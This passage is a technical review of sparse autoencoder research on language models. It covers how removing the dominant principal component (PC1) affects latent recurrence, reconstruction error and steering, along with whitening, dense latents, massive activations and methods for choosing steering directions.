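In the models where important latents had recurred less often than average, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Removing an arbitrary direction doesn't have this effect. Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct two sets of activations together. Bypassing PC1 raised recurrence among their top 50 latents from 3–4% to 83–93%, while bypassing a random direction resulted in 1–3%.

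### An equal budget

Bypass uses 65 numbers per token (64 latents and the PC1 coefficient), so some of its lower content error could come from the extra number. Delisle and Tan tested this by retraining the bypass SAEs with 63 active latents. The retrained SAEs kept 75% of the improvement in GPT-2, 80% in Pythia-1.4B, 68% in Gemma-2-2B and 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so most of the improvement comes from removing PC1.

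In Qwen, the few tokens with very large norms account for two-thirds of the improvement. Their content error fell by 88%, and the error on ordinary tokens fell by 15%. The drop on ordinary tokens is surprising because they have no massive activations to reconstruct. Yet the standard SAE used about 27 of its 64 active latents on PC1-aligned directions for ordinary tokens.

Centring probably explains this. The extreme tokens pull the mean towards themselves, so subtracting the mean gives every ordinary activation the same offset along PC1. Judging from the reported errors, this offset makes up about 95% of the squared length of a centred ordinary activation in Qwen. The standard SAE has to reconstruct it on every token, while bypass removes it.

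The loss figures in the table come from one SAE of each kind per model. In a separate comparison with three seeds, the bypass no longer helped GPT-2, which had a loss of 4.114 with and without it, but it still helped Pythia-1.4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

### Steering subject–verb agreement

If the corrected ranking finds latents that the model uses, editing them should change its behaviour. Delisle and Tan tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They copied the values of selected latents from the second sentence, the donor, into the first:

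h′ = h + λ Σⱼ [zⱼ(donor) − zⱼ(original)] dⱼ.

Here h is the original activation, zⱼ is the value of latent j, dⱼ is its direction, and λ sets the strength of the edit. An edit succeeded if it switched the model's preference between "is" and "are", and copying from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not switch it. The table shows the success rate with λ = 1 and up to five latents from each top 50. Post-hoc exclusion uses the standard SAE but ignores its PC1-aligned latents.

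| Model | Standard ranking | Post-hoc exclusion | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Success rates are low outside Gemma but depend on the strength of the edit. Doubling λ raised them to about 49% in GPT-2 and 72% in Pythia-1.4B with either correction, while the rate for the standard ranking stayed at zero. A single latent worked almost as well as five. The standard top 50 apparently contained no latent that could change the verb in these two models.

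Post-hoc exclusion, which requires no retraining, did about as well as bypass, so the improvement comes mainly from selecting better latents. The improvement doesn't extend reliably to other tasks. When the model had to choose which of two people receives something, neither correction raised success by more than about 2 percentage points, except in GPT-2, where success rose from 0.4% to between 10% and 12%.

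### Where bypass does not help

Delisle and Tan tested interpretability by having one language model describe each of the 100 most important latents and a second model use the description to predict which excerpts activate the latent. The score is the probability that the second model ranks an excerpt that activates the latent above one that doesn't, so random guessing gives 0.5.

With bypass, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B. It fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. Swapping the roles of the two language models gave similar declines, but Gemma's was within the margin of error. Scores for randomly chosen latents changed by about 0.03 at most.

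One possible reason for the fall in Llama is that its PC1-aligned latents are active almost only on the beginning-of-sequence marker. A latent that responds to one marker is easy to describe, even if it is an arbitrary fragment of PC1. High scores can also occur without any learned structure. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that many latents received high scores, although few recurred between runs.

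Bypass also made little difference to probing, in which a simple classifier predicts a text's topic or sentiment from a few latents. With 20 latents, average accuracy over four tasks changed by between −0.3 and +1.0 percentage points. PC1 contained little of the relevant information in the first place. Probing PC1 alone gave 38–40% accuracy, compared with about 35% for random guessing, and removing PC1 from the full activations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

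The benefit disappears where PC1 isn't dominant. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounted for only 11% of the variance, and recurrence among the top 50 latents was 96% without bypass and 92% with it. Bypass can also reduce recurrence across a whole dictionary. In DINOv2, an image model in which PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance, the share of latents that recurred fell from 29% to 17%, while content error fell only from 34.3% to 33.3%.

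### Corrections that keep the original objective

Post-hoc exclusion drops every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removed 0.7–3.9% of live latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. For an existing SAE, this correction takes the least work, but it can't recover the capacity that the SAE used for PC1.

The fixed threshold suits wide models better than narrow ones. In Pythia-70M, which has 512 coordinates, about 2.4% of random directions would exceed it. The rule removed 3.9% of that model's latents, and many of the removed latents may therefore have had no special connection with PC1. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, almost no random direction would exceed the threshold.

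Giving PC1 its own latent worked less well in GPT-2 than bypass, which takes PC1 out of the SAE's input. Starting one latent along PC1 helped recurrence about as much as bypass but raised content error. Fixing that latent in place throughout training was worse still, with a content error of 17.4% and 1,879 of 3,072 latents alive, compared with 14.4% and all 3,072 for bypass.

### Normalising or removing extreme tokens

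Per-token normalisation divides each centred activation by its length and saves the length to restore the scale afterwards. A variant, coordinate normalisation, also subtracts each vector's average over its coordinates. Norm filtering leaves extreme tokens out of training. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with each method and measured content error on all tokens, including the extreme ones. The last column is Qwen-2.5-7B's loss when it runs on the reconstructions.

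| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.7% | 32.3% | 19.8% | 2.505 |
| Bypass, 63 latents | 13.4% | 20.2% | 19.5% | 2.465 |
| Coordinate normalisation | 13.8% | 47.4% | 19.5% | 2.656 |
| Norm filtering | 7,687% | 25,329% | 2,427% | 2.866 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 2.465 |

Normalisation made little difference in GPT-2 and Gemma but did considerable harm in Qwen. With normalisation, the same relative error counts equally on every token during training. Once the original lengths are restored, that relative error on a token vector 40 times as long as the others becomes an error 40 times as large, and a squared error 1,600 times as large. This would do the most damage in a model with very long token vectors, such as Qwen.

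A filtered SAE is trained without extreme tokens, so its enormous errors on them are unsurprising. A fairer test also excludes those tokens from evaluation. On that test in GPT-2, the filtered SAE had a content error of 13.4%, the same as bypass and slightly better than the standard SAE's 13.6%. In Qwen, its error was 34.3%, worse than both the standard SAE (27.8%) and bypass (23.6%). The filter may have left the offset along PC1 in place, because removing the extreme tokens doesn't undo their effect on a mean computed beforehand.

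*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs for seven Qwen models, uses norm filtering to stabilise training, but the report doesn't give the cut-off. Extreme activations appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that the SAEs left 102–110% of the total variance unexplained across all tokens, which is worse than always outputting the mean. When tokens with extreme activations were excluded, the SAEs left 21–24% unexplained.

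In layer 18, total error was misleading in the opposite direction. For the SAE with 50 active latents, it was 22.5% on all tokens and 32.9% on ordinary ones, so including the extreme tokens, which the SAE couldn't handle, made the SAE look better. Content error on all tokens was over 2,000%. Anyone who runs a model on a filtered SAE's output should therefore pass the extreme tokens through unchanged.

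### Whitening and low-variance noise

Whitening rescales every principal component instead of only the first. If aᵢ is a centred activation's coordinate along component i, and λᵢ is that component's variance, the whitened coordinate is

yᵢ = aᵢ / √(λᵢ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. Unlike dividing each original coordinate by its standard deviation, whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates.

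To see what happens to noise, suppose that each component has signal variance sᵢ and the same noise variance σ², so that λᵢ = sᵢ + σ². After whitening, the noise variance in component i is

σ² / (sᵢ + σ² + ε).

With σ² = 1 and a negligible ε, the noise in a component with a signal variance of 999 falls to 0.001. In a component with no signal it stays at 1. The pure-noise component now has as much variance as the strongest signal. An SAE trained to minimise squared error on the whitened data in effect minimises

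Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / (λᵢ + ε),

where âᵢ is the reconstructed coordinate. An error of a given size costs 1,000 times as much in the noise component as in the signal component, so the SAE has a strong incentive to spend latents on noise.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that whitening eliminates dead latents but raises the same concern about low-variance directions. It suggests initializing the latents in the high-variance subspace as a gentler alternative that leaves the loss function unchanged. Wang and colleagues' Active Subspace Initialization works in much the same way.

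In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) argue for whitening. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and scored them on SAEBench, a set of standard tests. The table shows averages over both models and several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
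| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Classifying with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Affecting only one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening clearly improved classification with a single latent. The largest reported gain was 372% on the last measure, but the starting score was only 0.021, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below ordinary TopK ones. The last two measures didn't change significantly for TopK.

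Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that some of the directions they equalise may be noise. However, they describe undoing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, which restores the directions' original weighting in that part of the loss. Whitening would then affect their SAEs mainly through the encoder's inputs and, in ReLU SAEs, the sparsity penalty.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested intermediate degrees of whitening by replacing the weight 1/(λᵢ + ε) with 1/(λᵢ + ε)^α and raising α from 0 to 1. Higher values of α could reduce the share of latents that almost never recurred, but they substantially reduced the variance explained.

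### Whitening compared with bypass

On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced content error by 39.4% and bypass reduced it by 37.6%, both with 64 numbers per token. The model's loss was the same to three decimal places. Whitening raised total error to 2.4 times the standard value, while bypass lowered it. About three-quarters of the whitened SAE's total error lay along PC1, where it apparently did little harm to the model's predictions.

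The choice of ε may explain why whitening did so well. Delisle and Tan set it to a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen, the other 3,583 components share only 0.11% of the variance, so ε is about 320 times their average variance. Whitening therefore divides most of them by nearly the same number and leaves their relative sizes almost unchanged. It mainly shrinks PC1, which makes it similar to bypass.

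In Gemma-2-2B, an average component outside PC1 has slightly more variance than ε, so whitening equalises the content much more. Whitening raised content error slightly, from 19.8% to 20.0%, while bypass lowered it to 19.5%. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the more whitening altered the content, the worse it performed relative to bypass. The result for Qwen is therefore weak evidence about full whitening, where ε is close to zero.

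### Removing more than one component

If removing PC1 helps, removing further components might help more. Delisle and Tan tested this in layer 6 of Pythia-160M.

| Components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence among the top 50 | 4% | 86% | 90% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 84% |

Removing the first component gives nearly all of the improvement. This fits the spectrum, since PC1 accounts for 92.4% of the variance and PC2 for only 0.7%. But the later figures don't show whether removing one, two or 50 components works best. They come from two training runs, so each latent changes the result by 2 percentage points, and sampling error alone is around 5 points.

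Recurrence alone is also the wrong measure for choosing how many components to remove. Removing a component with meaningful content might not lower recurrence. Removing more components also leaves less for the SAE to reconstruct, since the method adds them all back exactly. An analyst could reach low total error by removing hundreds of components and learn almost nothing from the SAE. To choose the number well, an analyst would have to measure what the removed components contribute to the model and whether the SAE would have split them into interpretable latents.

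### How far released dictionaries are affected

Many researchers use SAEs published by others. Delisle and Tan compared content error with total error in several collections of these SAEs, mostly on 128-token texts. A ratio of 1 between the two errors means that PC1 does not mask any content error.

| Released SAEs | Median ratio of content error to total error |
|---|---|
| Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |
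| Pythia-160M, long texts | 1.5 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, early and middle layers without extreme tokens | about 1.03 |

The low ratios are partly due to preprocessing. The evaluations of Llama Scope and both Gemma collections exclude start, end and padding tokens. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each token. The ratio for one of them rises from 1.03 to 10.9 when Delisle and Tan measure error in the original activations instead of the normalised ones.

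The ratio also varied between layers, which the medians don't show. In Gemma Scope, it was about 1.04 in layers 9 and 35 of Gemma-2-9B but 1.56 in layer 21. In layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B, a Gemma Scope 2 SAE left 12% of total variance but 27% of content variance unexplained. Reconstruction can be poor even when the ratio is near 1, as with the Llama Scope SAEs, which left 32–44% of content variance unexplained. The audit measured only reconstruction, so it doesn't show how many of the most important latents in these collections would recur in another run.

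### Latents that vary within recurring subspaces

None of these corrections produces the same whole dictionary in every run, but the latents that differ between runs can still span similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this similarity in two ways.

For latents that recurred in at most 5% of other GPT-2 runs, the leading singular directions from one run captured nearly as much of another run's latents as of the first run's. A linear classifier trained to recognise these latents by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another.

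The shared subspace is large, however. These latents had an effective rank of about 500 out of 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of latents that nearly always recurred. Two random subspaces of that size would also overlap heavily. Delisle and Tan compare the overlap with chance for a related group, the latents most aligned with PC1. The subspaces from different runs agreed only partly, but more than random ones would. Their average squared cosine, which is 1 when one subspace contains the other, was 0.68 in GPT-2, where chance would give 0.59, and 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B, where chance would give 0.04.

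A latent that fails to recur can still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered features that no SAE had isolated, using synthetic data whose true features they knew. They took examples in which exactly one unstable latent was active, added that latent's contribution to the reconstruction error, and clustered the results. This required knowing in advance how many features were missing, which isn't possible with a real model.

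Their more practical remedy was to pool the latents of SAEs from several runs, remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 latents that recurred most often, and briefly train the new dictionary on about 2 million tokens. This dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained fewer unstable latents. Its score for automatic descriptions rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but its score for affecting only one class fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Even the brief training made some of the chosen latents less likely to recur, which suggests that directions specific to one run can be useful for reconstruction.

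## Whether a dominant direction is a feature

Corrections such as PC1 bypass assume that an SAE doesn't need to describe PC1. A similar question arises for dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, usually more than 10%. Some researchers treat them as training artefacts and others as features. Experiments on dense latents and on PC1 show that a direction can be real, and even necessary to the model, while carrying little information about the text.

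### Two views of dense latents

The argument against dense latents rests on the assumption behind SAEs that each token involves only a few of a model's many features. If that is right, a latent that is active on a third of all tokens is unlikely to match one of those features. The texts that activate it often have no obvious pattern. Training also does little to prevent such latents. TopK and JumpReLU limit how many latents are active on each token, and a latent that is active almost everywhere counts no more toward that limit on a given token than a rare one does. If the limit is too tight, the SAE may reach a lower training loss by blending several correlated features into one direction.

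On this view, the remedy is to change the training objective. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith, 2025) proposes a penalty that breaks frequent latents into rarer ones. It was part of an update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in prompts and reported a negative result.

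The case for dense latents is that some information is useful on every token. A model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict a full stop, so it might always keep that information in a fixed direction. An SAE would then need frequently active latents to reconstruct it. A reader commenting on the proposed penalty raised the related objection that frequently active latents might be the axes of a dense subspace. Splitting them could then improve interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features.

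### Opposite pairs on one line

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The likely reason is that an SAE's activations can't be negative. To rebuild a coordinate c that takes both signs along a direction d, the SAE needs two latents:

c d = max(c, 0) d + max(−c, 0) (−d).

One latent is active when c is positive and the other when c is negative. If c is positive on half of all tokens, each latent is active on half of them, although the model has only one signal.

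To measure this, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues compared each latent with every other, multiplied the cosine between their encoder weights by that between their decoder weights, and took the highest product as the latent's score. An exactly opposite pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found no such duplicates. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

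The number of dense latents can therefore be up to twice the number of directions they describe. The individual directions may also be arbitrary, because dense latents are often active together and an SAE can reconstruct a shared plane equally well with different pairs of axes. A workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs with different seeds recovered the same dense subspace but not the same latents.

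### What the retraining test proves

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data, using TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They set the part of each activation inside the dense latents' subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on the rest. If training created dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned them again, but it learned almost none. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. Longer training also didn't remove dense latents. Their number settled within about 100,000 steps and stayed there.

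The retraining test is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the activations, but it doesn't show that the directions are concepts. Suppose someone added an independent random number with a large variance to every activation along one direction. An SAE would probably devote an opposite pair of latents to that direction, and the pair would disappear if the SAE were retrained with the direction removed. The direction would then pass the test even though the random numbers encode nothing.

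The control matched the number of latents but not their variance. Dense latents probably account for more variance than the same number of rare ones, so removing them changes the data more. A stronger control would remove ordinary directions with the same total variance. The test also covers only one layer, and the dense latents in the last few layers occupy a different subspace from those in earlier layers.

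### What dense latents respond to

The signals that the latents respond to are better evidence of meaning. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted the dense latents of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B into six types.

| Type | Criterion | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from a text boundary above 0.4 in size | None |
| Context | Over 75% of the changes under steering go in the expected direction | Steering |
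| Output entropy | Over 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the 10 directions with the least effect on token scores | Ablation |
| Initial letters | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share an initial | None |
| Parts of speech | Word class predicts activity with a score above 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5 | None |
| PC1 | Cosine with PC1 above 0.75 | None |

The causal evidence is strongest for output entropy, the uncertainty of the model's prediction. The model uses a matrix to turn its final activation into token scores, and some directions in that activation barely affect the scores. In the last layer, only 0.4% of latents had more than a fifth of their encoder weight in the ten directions that affect the scores least. Three-quarters of these latents were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Ablating one pair of opposite latents made the model's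 predictions noticeably more confident.

A direction with almost no direct effect on the scores can still affect the prediction's certainty through normalisation. Before computing the scores, the model divides the activation by its overall size. A large value along an otherwise unused direction increases that size and shrinks every other coordinate, which makes the scores more equal and the prediction less certain. When the researchers held the divisor fixed, the ablation had a much smaller effect. Other latents of this type had little effect on entropy, and their role is unclear.

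Context latents, mostly in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text, and the active member of a pair often switches when the topic changes. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues steered the model towards each member of a pair and used another language model to judge which member's earlier examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 best pairs, the judgement was uncertain in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The latents may represent whatever the current topic is, but the researchers can't rule out a fixed, abstract property that is hard to describe.

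The evidence for position latents is only correlational. Across 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens, the researchers correlated the activation's value along each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and latents that track position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. Paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted purely for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph boundaries.

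In the last layer, 114 latents raised or lowered the scores of tokens with a particular initial letter. Only 21 of these were dense, but they made up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. In early layers, many dense latents separated nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words, with a score of about 0.8. Narrower classes, such as verbs alone, predicted their activity less well.

The leading principal components account for few of the dense latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One pair of latents pointing in opposite directions reconstructed most of PC1, but the other dense latents lay mostly outside the space spanned by even the top five components. The PC1 pair didn't fit any of the other types of dense latent, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity neither removed it nor produced many more like it.

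The six types cover less than half of the dense latents, and the researchers chose the thresholds for illustration. They suspect that some of the remaining latents are noisy mixtures of rarer features, as the artefact view would predict.

### Deleting PC1

PC1 is a useful test case because Delisle and Tan measured both how removing it affects the model's loss and how much information it carries. In the middle layer of each of eight models, they replaced each token's PC1 coefficient with its overall average. In a second experiment, they used the average at the same position in other texts. The table shows the original loss and how much each edit changed it. The last two columns are controls that remove PC2 or a random direction.

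| Model | Original loss | PC1 at overall average | PC1 at position average | PC2 removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | +2.010 | 0.000 | +0.147 | −0.001 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | +5.865 | +1.859 | −0.003 | +0.007 |
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | +0.799 | +0.004 | +0.290 | +0.009 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | +0.223 | +0.079 | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | +0.545 | +0.143 | +0.025 | +0.013 |
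| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | +0.411 | +0.303 | +0.078 | +0.001 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | +0.184 | +0.003 | −0.023 | +0.001 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | +0.330 | +0.002 | −0.094 | 0.000 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting PC1 raises the loss from 2.600 to 4.610, which makes the correct next token about seven times less likely on average (as a geometric mean). Replacing PC1 with its average across texts at each position eliminates this increase, so the model's performance depends on PC1 having the right value at each position but not on it varying between texts. The same is almost true of GPT-2 and the Gemma models.

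In Qwen-2.5-7B, deleting PC1 raises the loss from 2.578 to 8.443. Replacing its coefficient at each position with the average across texts brings the loss down only to 4.437, which repairs 68% of the damage. In Pythia-6.9B, the same replacement repairs only 26%. PC1 could carry information about the text in these models, but a simpler explanation is that they may need only a constant on certain tokens, which averaging by position fails to preserve. Their massive activations also occur after the first position, and the affected positions can differ between texts. Suppose one text in 50 has a coefficient of 1,000 at position 20 and the others have 0. The average is 20, so the extreme token loses 98% of its value and the tokens at that position in the other 49 texts get a coefficient of 20 instead of 0.

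Removing a random direction raised the loss by at most 0.013, so the loss of an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the damage from removing PC1. But this control changes the activations much less than removing PC1 does, because most directions have very little variance. An equally large change in another direction would be a better comparison. The results for PC2 show that variance is a poor guide to importance. In GPT-2, PC2 has at most about 3% of the variance, but removing it did more than a third as much damage as removing PC1. In Gemma-2-9B, removing PC2 improved the predictions.

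Delisle and Tan also removed PC1 from the output of individual feed-forward networks in earlier layers. In Llama's second layer, this raised the loss to 10.910, while removing a random direction left it at 2.600. Restoring the original PC1 coefficient in the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.819. The layers in between must therefore depend on PC1, and restoring it later can't undo the errors its removal caused in them.

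### How little PC1 predicts

Delisle and Tan measured how much information PC1 carries by fitting linear regressions that predicted several quantities from activations. The table shows the range across the same eight models. Surprisal is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.

| Quantity | Variation explained by PC1 alone | Explained by the rest of the activation |
|---|---|---|
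| Frequency of the current token | 0–1% | 92–94% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 2–6% | 60–78% |
| Position in the text | 17–26% | 68–95% |
| Surprisal of the next token | 2–32% | 19–34% |

PC1 predicts most of these quantities poorly, as it did topic and sentiment. The exception is surprisal in Llama, where PC1 explained 32% of the variation and the rest of the activation only 19%. The beginning-of-sequence marker probably explains this. PC1 identifies the marker, and the first real word of a text has high surprisal because it is hard to predict.

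Linear regression may understate what PC1 encodes, because a few very large values dominate the fit. In Pythia-1.4B, the size of the PC1 coefficient had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with token frequency, yet the regression explained only 0.2% of the variation. PC1 therefore carries some information about frequency, which other studies linked to outlier dimensions. But PC1 also correlated above 0.999 with the activation's norm, so it mostly separates long vectors from short ones.

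### Massive activations as built-in biases

A model may need a direction that carries no information about the input, because it uses the direction as a constant bias, like b in y = Wx + b. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by editing massive activations in the layer where they first appear.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
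|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting at most four massive values per text to zero ruined the smaller model, whereas zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Replacing the massive values with their average was harmless because Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged only those values and left the result on the same tokens. Delisle and Tan's overall average includes all the ordinary tokens, so substituting it removes nearly all of the value from the extreme tokens. Repeating Sun, Chen and colleagues' edit on Qwen-2.5-7B would show whether a constant is also enough for that model.

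The constant reaches other tokens through attention. After normalisation, a token with massive activations is close to a vector with two large entries and almost nothing else, so its value vector is nearly the same in every text. If C is the set of these tokens, the attention output for token i splits into two sums:

yᵢ = Σ(j in C) Aᵢⱼvⱼ + Σ(j not in C) Aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where A holds the attention weights and v the value vectors. In LLaMA2-7B, the first sum was almost identical for every token, so it worked like an added bias.

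If massive activations exist to supply this bias, a model with another source of it shouldn't need them. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value vector in each attention head. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations. Adding a special token at the start of each text did not prevent massive activations. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the model needs the bias and can get it without them. If so, the model depends on PC1 only because training happened to put the bias there.

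### The protected-channel experiment

Vemula (June 2026) tested a different explanation in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. The residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer, and massive activations might protect a stable signal from being overwritten. If so, a separate channel for the answer should make them unnecessary.

Vemula split the stream into a scratch stream D, which layers can write to and erase, and a protected stream C, which they can only add to:

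C(ℓ) = C(ℓ−1) + c(ℓ) P(D(ℓ)).

Here c(ℓ) is a gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map. By the end of training, the model computes its predictions only from C. The table shows the results for models with 290 million parameters. The size ratio is the average magnitude of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. Start concentration is the largest coordinate's magnitude on the first token divided by its average magnitude over all tokens.

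| Model and stream | Size ratio | Start concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Split model, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Split model, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Split model with a stronger sparsity penalty, protected stream | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier formed again in the protected stream, where it was smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token. A penalty on additions to that stream concentrated the outlier further. Vemula concludes that massive activations probably have a function, because they reappear wherever the model reads its answer.

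The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The protected stream receives its contents from the scratch stream through a map that starts as the identity, and the outlier was in coordinate 22 of both streams, so the model may have copied the outlier from the scratch stream. The standard model's start concentration was 1.01, meaning its largest coordinate was about as large on the first token as elsewhere. By that measure, the standard model had an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation on the first token.

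Normalising the queries and keys shrank the outlier and made it much weaker on the first token than elsewhere, while perplexity stayed within the same range of 55.4 to 57.7. At this scale, a model can therefore predict text about as well without a strong outlier on the first token. Vemula trained only one model per design and didn't test whether removing the outlier from the protected stream does any damage.

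### Applying the four tests

The table applies the four tests for a feature to three directions in Gemma 2 2B: a latent for whether the subject is singular or plural, a latent for position in the text, and PC1.

| Test | Subject-number latent | Position latent | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurs | Yes | Its subspace probably does | Yes, if texts begin with the marker |
| Varies with the input | Yes | Mainly with position | Mainly with position |
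| Affects the model | Yes | Untested | Yes |
| Makes sense to people | Yes | Yes | Only as a sign of the start marker |

The subject-number latent does best. In Delisle and Tan's agreement test, copying this latent alone switched the verb in 64.5% of cases, and changing only another noun never switched it. In the version of the test with up to five latents, the matching latents from another run worked almost as well, with an average cosine of 0.96. The evidence comes from simple sentence templates, so the latent might have a broader or narrower meaning in ordinary text.

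The position latent is easy to interpret, but no ablation shows that the model uses it. Delisle and Tan's comparison of averages could test this. If a latent tracks position in the whole text, replacing its value with the overall average removes the position signal, while replacing it with the average for each position keeps the signal. If only the overall average raised the loss, the model would be using the latent to track position. If neither average raised the loss, the model would apparently not be using the latent.

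PC1 shows most clearly how the tests can disagree. Deleting it raises Gemma's loss from 3.004 to 3.188, so the model depends on it. But restoring only its average at each position brings the loss back to 3.007, so differences between texts contribute almost nothing. PC1 also recurs only under certain conditions, since its share of the variance falls from 77% to 9% when the tokeniser doesn't add the start marker.

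Whether PC1 counts as a feature depends on what counts as a concept. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and to have a causal role. PC1 meets both conditions if "this token is the start marker" is a concept, but not if a concept has to concern what the text is about. PC1 is an important part of the model for someone studying how attention works, but a spurious direction for someone looking for topics or grammar, even though deleting it does far more damage than deleting a random direction.

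## Directions chosen by contrast or by non-Gaussian shape

PCA ranks directions only by variance, but two other approaches use more information. Steering methods compare activations from text that shows a chosen behaviour with activations from text that doesn't, and independent component analysis uses the shape of the activations' distribution along each direction.

### Three ways to choose a steering direction

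Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α is its strength. To make a model more cheerful, an analyst could collect activations from pairs of cheerful and neutral texts. The difference-of-means method subtracts the average neutral activation from the average cheerful one. PCA on paired differences subtracts the activations within each pair and takes the first principal component of the results.

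An unrelated difference can easily become that component. Suppose the first coordinate measures cheerfulness, the second reflects the topic, and four pairs have these differences:

(2, 6), (2, −6), (2, 6), (2, −6).

The mean difference is (2, 0), which points exactly along cheerfulness because the topic differences cancel. PC1 points along the topic instead, because cheerfulness differs by the same amount in every pair and so has no variance once PCA subtracts the mean. PC1 would still point along the topic without that subtraction, because the average squared difference is 36 for the topic and only 4 for cheerfulness.

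The mean points away from cheerfulness when the topic differences don't cancel out. If the second pair's topic difference were 6 instead of −6, the mean would be (2, 3), which is 56 degrees away from cheerfulness. Centred PCA can find the cheerfulness direction only if cheerfulness varies more from pair to pair than topic does. PCA also doesn't determine the sign, so the analyst has to work out which end of the line is cheerful.

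Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, propose a third method, which uses several classes of text, such as one for each emotion. They measure all activations from the grand mean, which is the average of the class means. The scatter matrix S of a class is the average of xxᵀ over its activations x. To steer towards a target class t, they compute

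A = S(t) − r × (average S of the other classes)

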